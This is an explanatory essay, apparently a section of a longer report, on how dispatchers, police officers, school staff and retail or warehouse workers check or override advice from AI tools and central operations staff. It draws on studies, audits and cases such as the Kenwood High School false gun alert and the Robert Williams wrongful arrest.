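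Most of the scheduling fixes in the company's review strengthen the centre. They include reserve staff for crew scheduling, software that can work through a backlog of broken schedules, and clearer rules for when to escalate a problem. Better electronic messaging between crews and schedulers should help the centre learn what crews already know. The published plan does not mention giving crews or airports more authority to solve problems themselves when the centre is overwhelmed.

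### AI route tools and who accepts their advice

Kwon describes Flyways, AI dispatch software that Alaska Airlines adopted from the start-up Airspace Intelligence. The airline's 100 or so dispatchers, each typically planning about 20 flights, used to gather weather and traffic information from many separate websites. Flyways puts it on one screen and suggests improvements while the dispatcher is planning, such as a small change of path that would catch better winds and save seven minutes. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each suggestion. The software also shows all the airline's flights together, so two dispatchers are less likely to send aircraft to Boston at the same moment without realising it. This solves part of the traffic problem from the 1990s, but only among one airline's own flights.

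During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, so they weren't approving everything automatically. But as with the pilots' overrides, the rate alone doesn't show how well they chose. To find out, the airline would have to compare how the accepted and rejected routes would have turned out.

The acceptance rate could also change without any change in dispatchers' judgment. When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, Flyways prompts for a reason, and Airspace Intelligence uses the answers to improve the software. This could make its routes better, or it could train the software to propose what dispatchers already prefer. Acceptance would rise either way, but in the second case dispatchers would become a less independent check because they and the software would begin to miss the same problems. The company says it filters out some of the data to stop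 the software from merely copying people.

Alaska Airlines, a Flyways customer, calculated that the tool saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022, but Kwon does not describe how the airline worked out what would have happened without it. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the start-up that sells Flyways, suspects that people will keep the job of judging the situation for a long time. He also says that the FAA doesn't need to add oversight, because a person still makes the decision. That argument depends on how well the dispatcher checks the route, and the flight-planning experiments suggest that this check can weaken once a finished route is on the screen.

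There is little public evidence on how AI affects dispatchers' judgment. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, a conceptual paper by Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher in Qatar, found few published studies of how dispatchers use AI predictions when they release flights. Akhtar worries that AI recommendations could lock in a dispatcher's first impression of a situation, and that dispatchers could lose the ability to recognise unusual problems from experience. The paper has no data on whether either is happening.

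### One operator, thirty aircraft

NASA has tested a ground station where software helps one person follow up to 30 aircraft. A dispatcher may already follow that many, as on the day of the Miami flight, but NASA's operator would watch them more closely. The station alerts the operator when an aircraft leaves its path or has bad weather ahead, or when a pilot fails to acknowledge a cockpit warning. It is similar to the alerting software that Smith and colleagues had discussed, and the alert for unacknowledged warnings covers one kind of missing action. An alert about weather on the route might well have brought the Miami flight back to its dispatcher's attention.

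In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four dispatchers and two pilots each work through two 50-minute sessions. In each session, about six aircraft had to divert because of bad weather, a mechanical fault or a sick passenger. A program ranked the possible airports. In one session, the operators could also see and change how much weight the program gave to factors such as distance and medical care. In the paper's example, the program sent a sick passenger to Cheyenne although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne's airport was only three nautical miles from a trauma centre.

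All six people preferred the station with the extra features. On a nine-point scale, their average confidence in their own diversions was 7.8 with the features and 6.3 without. The paper reports only ratings, so it doesn't establish whether the diversions were better. Every planned problem began with an alert or a radio call from the pilot, so the trial couldn't test the warning about over-reliance. Testing that would require a problem that triggered neither. In slides with the same title, Brandt, Russell and colleagues add that participants thought there were too many spoken announcements.

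Another NASA trial did measure behaviour. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as "super dispatchers", each diverting six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. Sometimes the program showed only its recommended airport. At other times it also gave its estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, with or without its reasons.

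When the pilots saw only the recommendation, they opened the weather report or approach chart behind it 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 44% when they also saw the estimate. Adding the reasons made little further difference. Pilots were more selective about looking for other airports. With the estimate on screen, they looked for alternatives for about 77% of the aircraft with a risky landing ahead but only about 38% of those with a safe one. They followed the program's advice between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the display and the risk.

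Sadler and colleagues treat the reduced checking mainly as a benefit, since it saves work and accompanies greater trust. That may be right if the estimates are accurate. But the program always recommended the best available airport by its own calculations, and the researchers included no faulty estimates. The trial shows that people check less when a tool gives them a number, but not how many errors they would miss when the number is wrong.

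The pilots in this trial could also divert an aircraft without consulting its captain or a controller. Under today's US rules, the captain would have the final say. But NASA developed the station as part of research into flying airliners with fewer pilots on board, and a captain flying alone in an emergency would probably have less time to question a diversion sent from the ground.

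## Real-time crime centres and the judgment of patrol officers

Patrol officers driving to an emergency also receive advice from people who can see more, and have little time to question it too. In the United States, this advice increasingly comes from a real-time crime centre, an idea New York City's police pioneered in 2005. CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a technology brief for police forces, cites a trade association's estimate that more than 300 agencies now have one. A civil liberties group puts the number at over 150.

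### What happens during a live call

Suppose someone phones 911 to report a robbery outside a shop. Analysts at the centre usually learn of it when the call appears in the dispatch system. In some cities they can also listen to the caller without waiting for the dispatcher's summary. They open the nearest cameras, check which number plates the roadside readers have just recorded, and look up earlier police reports about the address or the people involved. If the city has drones, they may send one.

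The analysts then pass on what seems useful by radio, phone or a note in the dispatch system. This might be a description, a still image, a plate number or a warning about the scene. The officer decides how to approach, whom to stop and whether to make an arrest. Alerts from plate readers and gunshot sensors can also go straight to patrol officers without an analyst checking them first.

Two cases from Seattle show how the centre's role can vary. After gunfire near Aurora Avenue North, according to Newstalk 870, analysts watched the suspect on camera, sent an image to the officers on their way and told them which way he was escaping. In the other case, described in MyNorthwest's *Seattle’s Real Time Crime Center triples arrest odds, according to police review*, an officer who had taken a rape report kept returning to the neighbourhood until he saw what looked like the suspect's car. He called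 the centre, where analysts checked the previous day's video, found the car a witness had described and matched the plate. This gave him a fairly independent check on his own suspicion, whereas the officers near Aurora Avenue began with the analysts' suspicion and had to check it themselves.

In both cases the officers kept the authority to decide, so the main risks to their judgment are that they stop looking carefully for themselves or that the message leaves out something they need to know.

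By 2026 many centres used software such as Fusus, made by the police technology company Axon. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes Fusus as combining data from body cameras, dashboard cameras, 911 dispatch, gunshot sensors and some private cameras. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled. Police told NPR that the main benefit is speed, because analysts no longer have to search dozens of separate systems.

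The software can also search the video itself. Barnett (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* that Seattle's centre, which opened in 2025 and draws on more than 500 cameras, can search for vehicles, purses and clothing colours. The city bars its police from using face recognition. In one test, a search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon. An analyst will reject a pigeon at a glance, but the wrong man in grey clothes is harder to reject, especially if the software has not found the right one. False matches and false alerts have already led police to detain innocent people.

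### Whether the centres reduce crime or help to solve it

Researchers have studied Chicago's centres most closely. After murders in the city rose by about 60% in 2016, the police department began opening centres in individual districts, and 20 districts had one by 2019. Each centre had a supervisor, two officers and a civilian crime analyst, and held daily briefings on where crime was happening.

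*Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Hollywood, McKay and colleagues, 2019), an evaluation for the research organisation RAND, estimated that the centres reduced crime by between 3% and 17%. It used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in crime in districts without a centre from the change over the same period in districts that opened one.

This method works only if the two groups of districts would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chicago gave priority to the districts with the highest levels and largest recent increases in gun violence, and a calmer year often follows an unusually violent one. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, tried to correct for this by using data from smaller police beats and testing which comparison groups best matched the districts' earlier record. They found that shootings and violent felonies fell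 by 32% in the first month and by 21% over the first three months, but detected no change in arrests, stops or use of force. Their research centre had provided the districts with analytical support, a potential conflict of interest that they discuss.

Kapustin and colleagues see the centres mainly as a management change that improved daily planning and gave district commanders more information. If they are right, the fall in violence may have had little to do with what analysts told officers during live calls.

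Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, studied whether the same centres helped to solve crimes. A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, usually because they have arrested and charged someone. Arietti compared 23 districts over 84 months, accounting for how many cameras each district had and whether it had gunshot sensors. The centres were associated with clearance rates 5% higher for violent crime, 12% higher for property crime and 11% higher overall. At Chicago's average rates, this would mean solving about 42% of violent crimes instead of 40%, and about 18.5% of property crimes instead of 16.5%.

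The overall result is more robust than the results for violent and property crime, which were no longer statistically significant when Arietti excluded cases that police had cleared without an arrest, for example because the suspect had died.

A clearance rate can also rise because there are fewer crimes. If police had solved the same number of cases while crime fell by the 3% to 17% that Hollywood and colleagues estimated, the clearance rate would have risen by 3% to 20%. That range includes all three of Arietti's results. The assumption is extreme, since police would presumably have solved some of the crimes that didn't happen, but the fall in crime could still account for part of the improvement.

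Miami has one centre for the whole city. Guerette and Przeszlowski's 2023 evaluation, which Arietti summarises, compared 648 violent crimes that received help from the centre with a sample of cases that did not. The odds of clearance were 66% higher with the centre's help, though police took about as long to clear cases either way. CJTTEC describes the assisted cases as "66% more likely to be solved", which overstates the result. If police solved 40% of the comparison cases, for instance, 66% higher odds would mean solving about 53% of the assisted cases, roughly a third more.

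The comparison accounted for neighbourhood, type of crime and other details of each case. But the centre helped with fewer than 3% of the city's 24,059 violent crimes during the study, and analysts may have picked cases where they could help, such as those with a camera pointing at the scene. Those cases might have been easier to solve anyway. *An Extended Impact Evaluation of Real-Time Crime Center (RTCC) Technologies* (Guerette, Przeszlowski and colleagues, 2025) followed up with another study of violent crime outcomes. Three of its six authors are Miami police officers who had helped develop and maintain the centre.

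Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports a still larger effect. Across 220,000 responses to 911 calls over nine months, officers were three times more likely to arrest the offender when they worked with the centre's analysts. Analysts are presumably more likely to join a call when there is a suspect to find, which could explain much of this difference. The department also counts any action by an analyst as support, even if it yields nothing useful, according to an independent audit quoted in Barnett's *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*. By that definition, the centre assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025.

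Baltimore's results seem to point the other way. In 2018 the city opened district centres modelled on Chicago's. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) evaluates four of them using ten years of crime data and a micro-synthetic control, which weights many small areas without a centre so that together they match the earlier crime record of the areas that got one. Results varied between districts, but the centres were generally associated with more recorded crime, especially crimes against people and incidents outdoors.

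The evaluation suggests the centres probably helped police detect and record crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. That is plausible, since outdoor incidents are the ones street cameras can capture. But recorded crime is a poor way to judge a centre if a fall counts as success in Chicago and a rise does in Baltimore. Shootings and murders are a better measure because police are less likely to miss them.

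### District centres and city-wide centres

Chicago and Baltimore put their centres in police districts, while most forces run one for the whole force. Hayek's argument would favour district centres. An analyst who works in a district every day may know that a certain alley is a short cut to the station, or that a certain man always runs from the police. Officers who know the analyst personally may also find it easier to question a tip. But analysts in a city-wide centre can follow a car across district lines and notice that the same gang has robbed shops in four districts.

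None of these studies can separate the effect of a centre's location from that of its technology. Each compares places or cases that had a centre's help with ones that didn't, and none compares a district centre with a city-wide one. In Chicago the new rooms came with extra technology, analysts and daily planning meetings. Arietti's controls for cameras and gunshot sensors partly separate the centre's effect from that of the equipment that feeds it, but the estimate still combines the effects of the staff, the meetings, the software and the location.

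Comparing cities doesn't help much either. Chicago and Baltimore both chose district centres and got different results. Miami's 66% applies only to the few cases that its centre took on, so it can't be compared directly with Chicago's 5%. If Miami's centre raised clearance in those cases from 40% to 53%, it would have raised the city's rate for all violent crime by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas Chicago's 5% amounts to about 2 points.

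A Chicago district is also not very local, with about 125,000 residents on average. Arietti notes that the districts serve more people than most US police departments do. A city could run a better test by giving all its districts the same staff and software, then randomly choosing which districts have their analysts in the local station rather than at headquarters.

### What officers report about the information

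The most detailed evidence on how officers use a centre comes from Florida. Brancale, Stults and colleagues (2024), in *Use and Perceptions of Technology and Real Time Crime Centers*, surveyed three agencies in Tallahassee and Leon County in spring 2023. They received 248 replies, a response rate of 44%, and about two-thirds came from line officers. Four in five respondents had used the local sheriff's crime centre in the past year. Among those who had:

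- over 70% said that its information had changed their approach to a call because of concerns about officer safety;
- about 65% said the same about public safety;
- over 95% said that the information was accurate;
- about two-thirds said that it came quickly.

So officers at least believe that the centre affects what they do. But an officer who approached more cautiously because of a warning about a gun would give the same answer whether the warning was correct or false. The accuracy figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it means that nearly all the users thought the information was accurate, not that 95% of it was. An officer who stops the wrong person and lets him go may never learn that the tip was wrong.

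A few respondents also added critical comments. One said that it was sometimes "easier to just do it myself", which suggests that this officer could still do the work without the centre. Another recalled that the centre had failed to identify a number plate that was "one character off". Someone had made that mistake before the centre became involved, and the analysts didn't correct it.

Officers with less than five years' experience tended to be among the heaviest users of police technology, while those with more than 20 years generally used it least. This recalls Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learned to do the job by hand. But younger officers may simply be more comfortable with technology, and the survey didn't test how well officers worked without it.

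Evidence from Chicago comes closer to measuring officers' behaviour. The city's centres used a prediction tool that randomly varied which high-crime areas it showed to officers. Kapustin and colleagues used this variation to measure how closely each district followed the tool, and found that districts differed. However, a district could score low because its officers ignored good advice or because they knew of somewhere that needed them more. As with the pilots and dispatchers, counting overrides doesn't show whether they were good decisions.

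No published evaluation of a crime centre seems to measure officers' own judgment, or how often they notice and correct the centre's mistakes. Arietti cites a survey of 44 agencies with a centre, in which fewer than half said they documented its effect on outcomes such as crime, officer safety or clearance rates.

Crime and clearance figures can't fill this gap. Suppose the centres in two cities each send officers 100 tips, of which 90 point to the right person and 10 to the wrong one. Officers in the first city recognise eight of the wrong tips when they arrive, while officers in the second recognise only two. The second city's officers stop six more innocent people, but if they release them all a few minutes later, the two cities' clearance rates will be the same. If they arrest one of the six and prosecutors charge him, the second city's clearance rate will be higher, at least until someone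 discovers the mistake.

The figures also would not show deskilling. Officers who could no longer assess a scene without help might still make many arrests as long as they kept getting tips that were mostly right.

### How a tip could prevent a mistake or cause one

Without a crime centre, an officer on the way to a call may know only what the caller told the dispatcher, and the caller may be frightened, mistaken or lying. An analyst at a centre can use cameras to check the caller's account independently. If a caller reports a man with a rifle, for example, the analyst might see that he is carrying a fishing rod and tell the officer before anyone draws a gun. CJTTEC mentions fewer false arrests as a possible benefit of the centres, but gives no estimate of the effect.

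The same kind of message could cause a mistake if the analyst picked out the wrong man. An officer told that the suspect is wearing a grey top and walking north may look for a grey top and pay less attention to everyone else. If the man in the grey top reaches into his pocket, the officer may assume he is reaching for a weapon. Officers might check that the man fits the description without asking whether the analyst described the right man, much as pilots in the flight-planning experiments tended not to question the forecast. The comparison is loose, since the pilots sat at a desk and had time to look at other routes.

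AI search could make such a mistake harder to catch. If the software finds a clip of the wrong man and the analyst accepts it, the officer may receive only a description based on that clip. The software's result, the analyst's decision and the officer's identification then appear to confirm one another, but all three depend on the same clip.

The wording of the message may matter too. If the analyst says "The suspect is walking north" instead of describing what they saw ("A man in a grey top walked north a minute after the robbery"), the officer doesn't know how the analyst reached that conclusion and can't tell how doubtful it is. Sending the clip with the message would help if the officer had time to watch it.

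Police could test these ideas in a training simulator. They could show officers the same scenes after a correct tip, a wrong tip or no tip, vary the tip's wording, and count how often officers stopped the wrong person. Repeating the no-tip scenes a few years after a force opened its centre would also test for deskilling.

### The Seattle audit of November 2026

The Policing Project at New York University School of Law produced the audit that criticised Seattle's figures. According to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026), the 77-page audit makes 19 recommendations but takes no position on whether the city should keep or expand the centre. It was not designed to test whether the centre works. Barry Friedman of the Policing Project explained in PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) that such a test would need social scientists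 to find a control group and show that police couldn't have solved the cases some other way. The University of Pennsylvania is working on such an evaluation, due in early 2027.

The most disputed recommendation would generally require police to get a warrant before using footage from several cameras to trace a person's past movements. Police could still track someone without a warrant while responding to a live incident, in order to prevent harm, the destruction of evidence or a suspect's escape. They could also check the cameras at a crime scene to see who had been there.

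Requiring a warrant would add an independent check, since a judge outside the investigation would have to agree that there were grounds for the search. But the audit found that most of the centre's work supports officers responding to 911 calls, and the rule would leave that work largely unchanged. Officers also have the least time to question a tip on those calls.

The auditors also recommended stronger internal audits, limits on how long police keep footage, and more openness about private cameras. *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (Gaitán, 2026) reports that they called for a public dashboard showing how police use the system, and found that some safeguards rested on informal procedures instead of written policy. FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) adds that they urged the city to fix the problem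 of AI searches that leave no log.

The day after the audit came out, Mayor Katie Wilson announced that the city would expand the camera network and adopt several of the recommendations, including clearer access logs and regular audits. She left out the warrant requirement, saying that police don't use the centre to trace people's past movements. A police spokesman confirmed this, but Barnett notes that no explicit policy forbids the practice.

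Better logs would help researchers measure how often the software and the analysts are wrong. To learn how often officers catch those mistakes, Seattle would also have to record what the analysts told each officer and what the officer found on arrival.

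## Police acting on a false alert: Kenwood High School and wrongful face-recognition arrests

On the evening of 20 October 2025, AI software monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a crisp packet as a gun. The school district's central safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. Official reviews and body-camera footage show what police heard beforehand and what they found on arrival.

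### Who knew what at Kenwood

Allen was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. The software, made by Omnilert, searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at this alert first and forwarded it to the district, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police.

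| Time | What happened | Who knew the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The district received the alert | None of the recipients |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it | Those three, and anyone who read the cancellation |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The same people; the principal had not noticed the cancellation |
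| 7:23 | The first patrol officer arrived | The same people; the responding officers had not seen the cancellation |
| After the search | Officers found no gun and looked at the image | The officers at the scene as well |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to the Baltimore Banner, the office found that the alert went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone doing that on a phone could easily overlook a second text cancelling the alert. She also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

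The principal had reported an alert, but by then the first patrol officer was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording left out that the alert came from software and that nobody had reported seeing a gun in person. At least one officer learned the source at some point. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, relays an account from the students' lawsuit in which an officer remarks after the search, "It's the Omnilert." According to the lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched all four boys.

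WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers gathered round the image after the search and several decided it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They already knew that Allen was unarmed, which would have made the bag easier to see, so this doesn't prove they would have recognised it on the drive there. But the district's reviewers had reached the same conclusion without that knowledge.

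### Why the case cuts both ways

District staff, who were the central check, correctly rejected an alert that both the software and the company's reviewers had let through. If the alert had gone only to them, the incident would have ended at 7:06. But the district also sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes", and the principal's copy led to the police response. She didn't know what the central staff had decided, so she wasn't overriding them.

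But their correction never reached the officers who acted. One police official had helped to cancel the alert, yet colleagues from the same department still arrived believing that someone at the school was armed, and they drew their guns before anyone there checked the claim. Officers who expect an armed suspect have strong reasons to draw before they look, so the better chance to catch the error was probably in the six minutes between the principal's report and their arrival. Someone taking the call could have asked whether anyone had seen the gun in person, or whether the safety office had confirmed the alert.

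The principal looked for herself, but at the same video that had triggered the alert. That made her a weak independent check, since whatever made the software mistake the packet for a gun could mislead her too. A person who could see the boys directly, or a camera at another angle, would have been a better check.

It would be risky for principals to leave guns to the central staff. If the software misses a gun, the staff get no alert to review, and people at the school have to raise the alarm. Matthews describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, which alleges that Omnilert's system failed to identify the attacker's handgun before he fired. A district could require principals to check the status of an AI alert before passing it on, but leave them free to call the police about a gun they have seen themselves.

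### How unusual was it?

The inspector general found that the company's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts the service forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts to the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

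In their lawsuit, the students treat this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. Even so, a principal who knew these figures would have had good reason to doubt any single alert. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability that the object in the Kenwood alert was a gun at 90%.

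A single case like Kenwood can't establish how often cancelled alerts lead to a police response. The district has received thousands of alerts, but the published figures don't include how many cancelled ones somebody passed on, or how many times a principal was about to call and then noticed the cancellation. Cases in which nobody is handcuffed are also much less likely to reach the news. The same limit applies to the arrests and traffic stops below. Known failures show how an error can go uncorrected, but researchers would also need to count the errors that people caught to estimate how often this happens.

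### What the reviews changed

Each organisation defended its own part. Omnilert told Tsui and Sottile that "the process functioned as intended" (*Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* quotes the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, as saying that the program "did what it was supposed to do"; she rejected calls for a comprehensive evaluation. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. All three statements could be partly true, because the failure happened as the alert passed from one organisation to another.

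The district's first changes, in October 2025, were mostly reminders. Administrators are to contact a named safety or schools director if an alert worries them, and police reminded school officers of their after-hours procedures. In November, the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training took place, because the district provided no attendance records. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

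The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials in November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system. It would also require dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

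These proposals seem to address the failure better than more training would, since training relies on a frightened principal remembering the procedure. An automatic record in the dispatch system could have stopped the response even after she missed the text. But it would work only if the call-taker knew the report came from Omnilert, and "a suspicious person with a weapon" doesn't convey that.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit face match

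Detroit police had much longer to check the information that led them to arrest Robert Williams. In 2018 a security camera recorded a suspected shoplifter at a Shinola watch shop. Face-recognition software compares an image like this with stored photographs and returns the closest matches. According to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024), the software flagged Williams's driving-licence photograph as a likely match. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* reports that police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face match.

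A likely match means only that two faces look similar. The software can return a close resemblance even when the database has no photograph of the real thief. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as proof of where the suspect was that day. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, argued in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that police treated matches as a magic bullet rather than leads to corroborate.

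Detroit police did use a second check, a photo lineup, but it was a poor one. According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every wrongful arrest in the city that involved face recognition relied on a lineup based solely on a face match. A witness who guesses from a lineup of six will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But if software has already searched a large database for the face most like the thief's, a witness who goes by resemblance will probably choose the same face, so the lineup appears to confirm the match but largely repeats it.

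A judge also had to approve the arrest. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application. The parties settled, so this remains an allegation. If it is true, the judge had the authority to stop the arrest but lacked the information to see why that was necessary.

The ACLU says Detroit had no face-recognition policy when police used the technology in Williams's case. The department adopted one in 2019, a few months before his arrest. According to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, the policy described a result as "an investigative lead" and stated in capital letters that officers must not consider it a positive identification. That warning didn't prevent the arrest. A detective could agree that a match was only a lead and still think a lineup had confirmed it.

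The 2024 settlement deals with this more directly. Under the terms listed by the ACLU of Michigan, police need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime, in addition to a face match, before they can hold a lineup. Examiners who run the searches must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers what makes a result less reliable. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires examiners and investigators to record each search on standard forms, which should make any doubts about a match more likely to reach the judge.

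Detroit also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. The audit could show how many warrants rested on weak evidence, but not how many false matches detectives caught before seeking a warrant.

Other cities have continued to make similar mistakes. The opinion article *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites at least three cases reported in the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match.

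Some frontline officers may also have permission to ignore the best evidence that a match is wrong. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, on Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Thompson said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was "definitive", and that an officer may disregard even a birth certificate if the app indicates that someone is not a citizen. This is a politician's account of what officials said, and it may not be accurate.

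### Drivers stopped because of their travel pattern

In 2025 the Associated Press journalists Byron Tau and Garance Burke revealed that the US Border Patrol was using AI to search records from number-plate readers. According to Laperruque's summary of their report, the system labels vehicles suspicious based on where and how they travel, and flags them for officers to pull over. In October 2026 Jay Stanley of the ACLU described how an officer stopped a woman in September 2025 during a road trip across several states. The officer, who claimed to be with the FBI, told her that software had flagged her driving pattern as suspicious. Stanley also listed stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

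The news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that teams at the Department of Homeland Security were also choosing people to stop and search based on patterns in their finances. In these accounts, officials' stated reasons for particular stops came out when drivers asked questions or went to court. The accounts show that such stops happen, but not how many drivers the software flags or how many of those drivers have done anything wrong.

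An officer at the roadside has little chance of correcting this kind of error. At Kenwood, police could search Allen and establish that he had no gun, but a driver can't easily disprove that a journey was suspicious. Even if the boot is empty, the officer may think the driver has already delivered something. The officer also may not know why the software flagged the journey. In an Oregon case about an immigration raid, an ICE officer testified that the raid followed a lead from ELITE, a tool built by Palantir, and that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

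Laperruque says the reported traffic stops involved parallel construction, in which police give a separate legal reason for a stop and leave out the tip that prompted it. The practice can also keep the system's operators from learning about their mistakes. If an officer finds nothing and records only a minor traffic offence, the stop won't count as a false alarm, and the software may flag the same driver again.

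## Logistics: store, warehouse and delivery workers who override the central plan

Retailers and delivery companies can find out more easily than police whether someone was right to reject a system's advice. A retailer can see whether a product sold, and it can compare shops that follow the system with shops where staff decide.

### Products that buyers kept and orders that managers moved

A US car parts retailer used a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular shops. It forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The company's buyers could overrule the tool and keep a part on the shelf, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

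*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right to override the tool. For each part, the retailer drew a separate random sample of about 15% of the shops concerned, enforced the tool's advice there, and let the buyers' decisions stand in the rest. Over 12 months, the overrides reduced profit on the flagged parts by 5.77%. Because each part had its own sample, this figure does not cover everything the shops sold.

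Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts new to the market, but lowered it for parts whose sales had levelled off or were falling. Most parts had flat or falling sales, so the losses outweighed the gains.

The likely explanation is that the tool had almost no sales history for new parts, while the buyers could ask suppliers. Dealerships do most repairs while a car is under warranty, and they get their parts from the same manufacturers that supply the retailer, so a supplier learns early which new parts are selling. Interviewees told the researchers that buyers and suppliers discuss this constantly. The experiment didn't vary what the buyers knew, so it can't confirm that these conversations made the difference.

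These buyers worked at head office, not on the front line. The tool had the shop-by-shop information, and the buyers had industry news that nobody had turned into data. Head office therefore had the kind of knowledge that Hayek expected the person on the spot to have, so the trial is better evidence for human judgment in general than for local judgment.

It also suggests that letting buyers overrule the tool only on new parts would work better than giving them full discretion or none. George Mason University proposes another division of work, in which buyers choose which products to carry and the algorithm allocates them among the shops.

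*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores in a supermarket chain that used automated ordering. Store managers consistently moved orders from the busiest days to earlier, quieter ones. By the system's logic, this would be a mistake, because the stock arrived before the store needed it.

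But the system left out the work of unpacking. A manager knows that a large delivery on a busy day takes staff away from customers. The system also left out the extra sales that fuller or better-arranged shelves might bring, which seemed to be another reason for the managers' changes. The researchers inferred these motives from the kinds of product whose orders the managers moved. They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the unpacking more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

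*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, is less favourable to store managers. They delayed ordering when the system recommended it, rushed to order when it didn't, and tended to inflate the quantities. The paper attributes this to behavioural biases, which may be right, but the supermarket managers also ordered on days when the system recommended nothing, and they did so to spread their work. A company needs to check what its system leaves out before it calls such a change a bias.

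### Alibaba's packers and the larger box

In warehouses run by Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items, aiming to minimise empty space. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for about 5.8% of packages. Slides titled *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) report that roughly three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and that switching was associated with about 50% more packing time.

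The researchers give two reasons why packers depart from the instructions. Sometimes packers have information that the algorithm lacks, such as when they can feel that a coat will fold flat and fit into a smaller box. At other times the prescribed arrangement works on a computer but is too fiddly to do by hand, so a packer may try twice, give up and fetch a bigger box.

The researchers built a new algorithm that uses past packages to predict when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box, and in those cases prescribes the larger box from the start. This wastes some cardboard when the packer would have managed with the smaller box, but avoids a delay when the packer would have switched.

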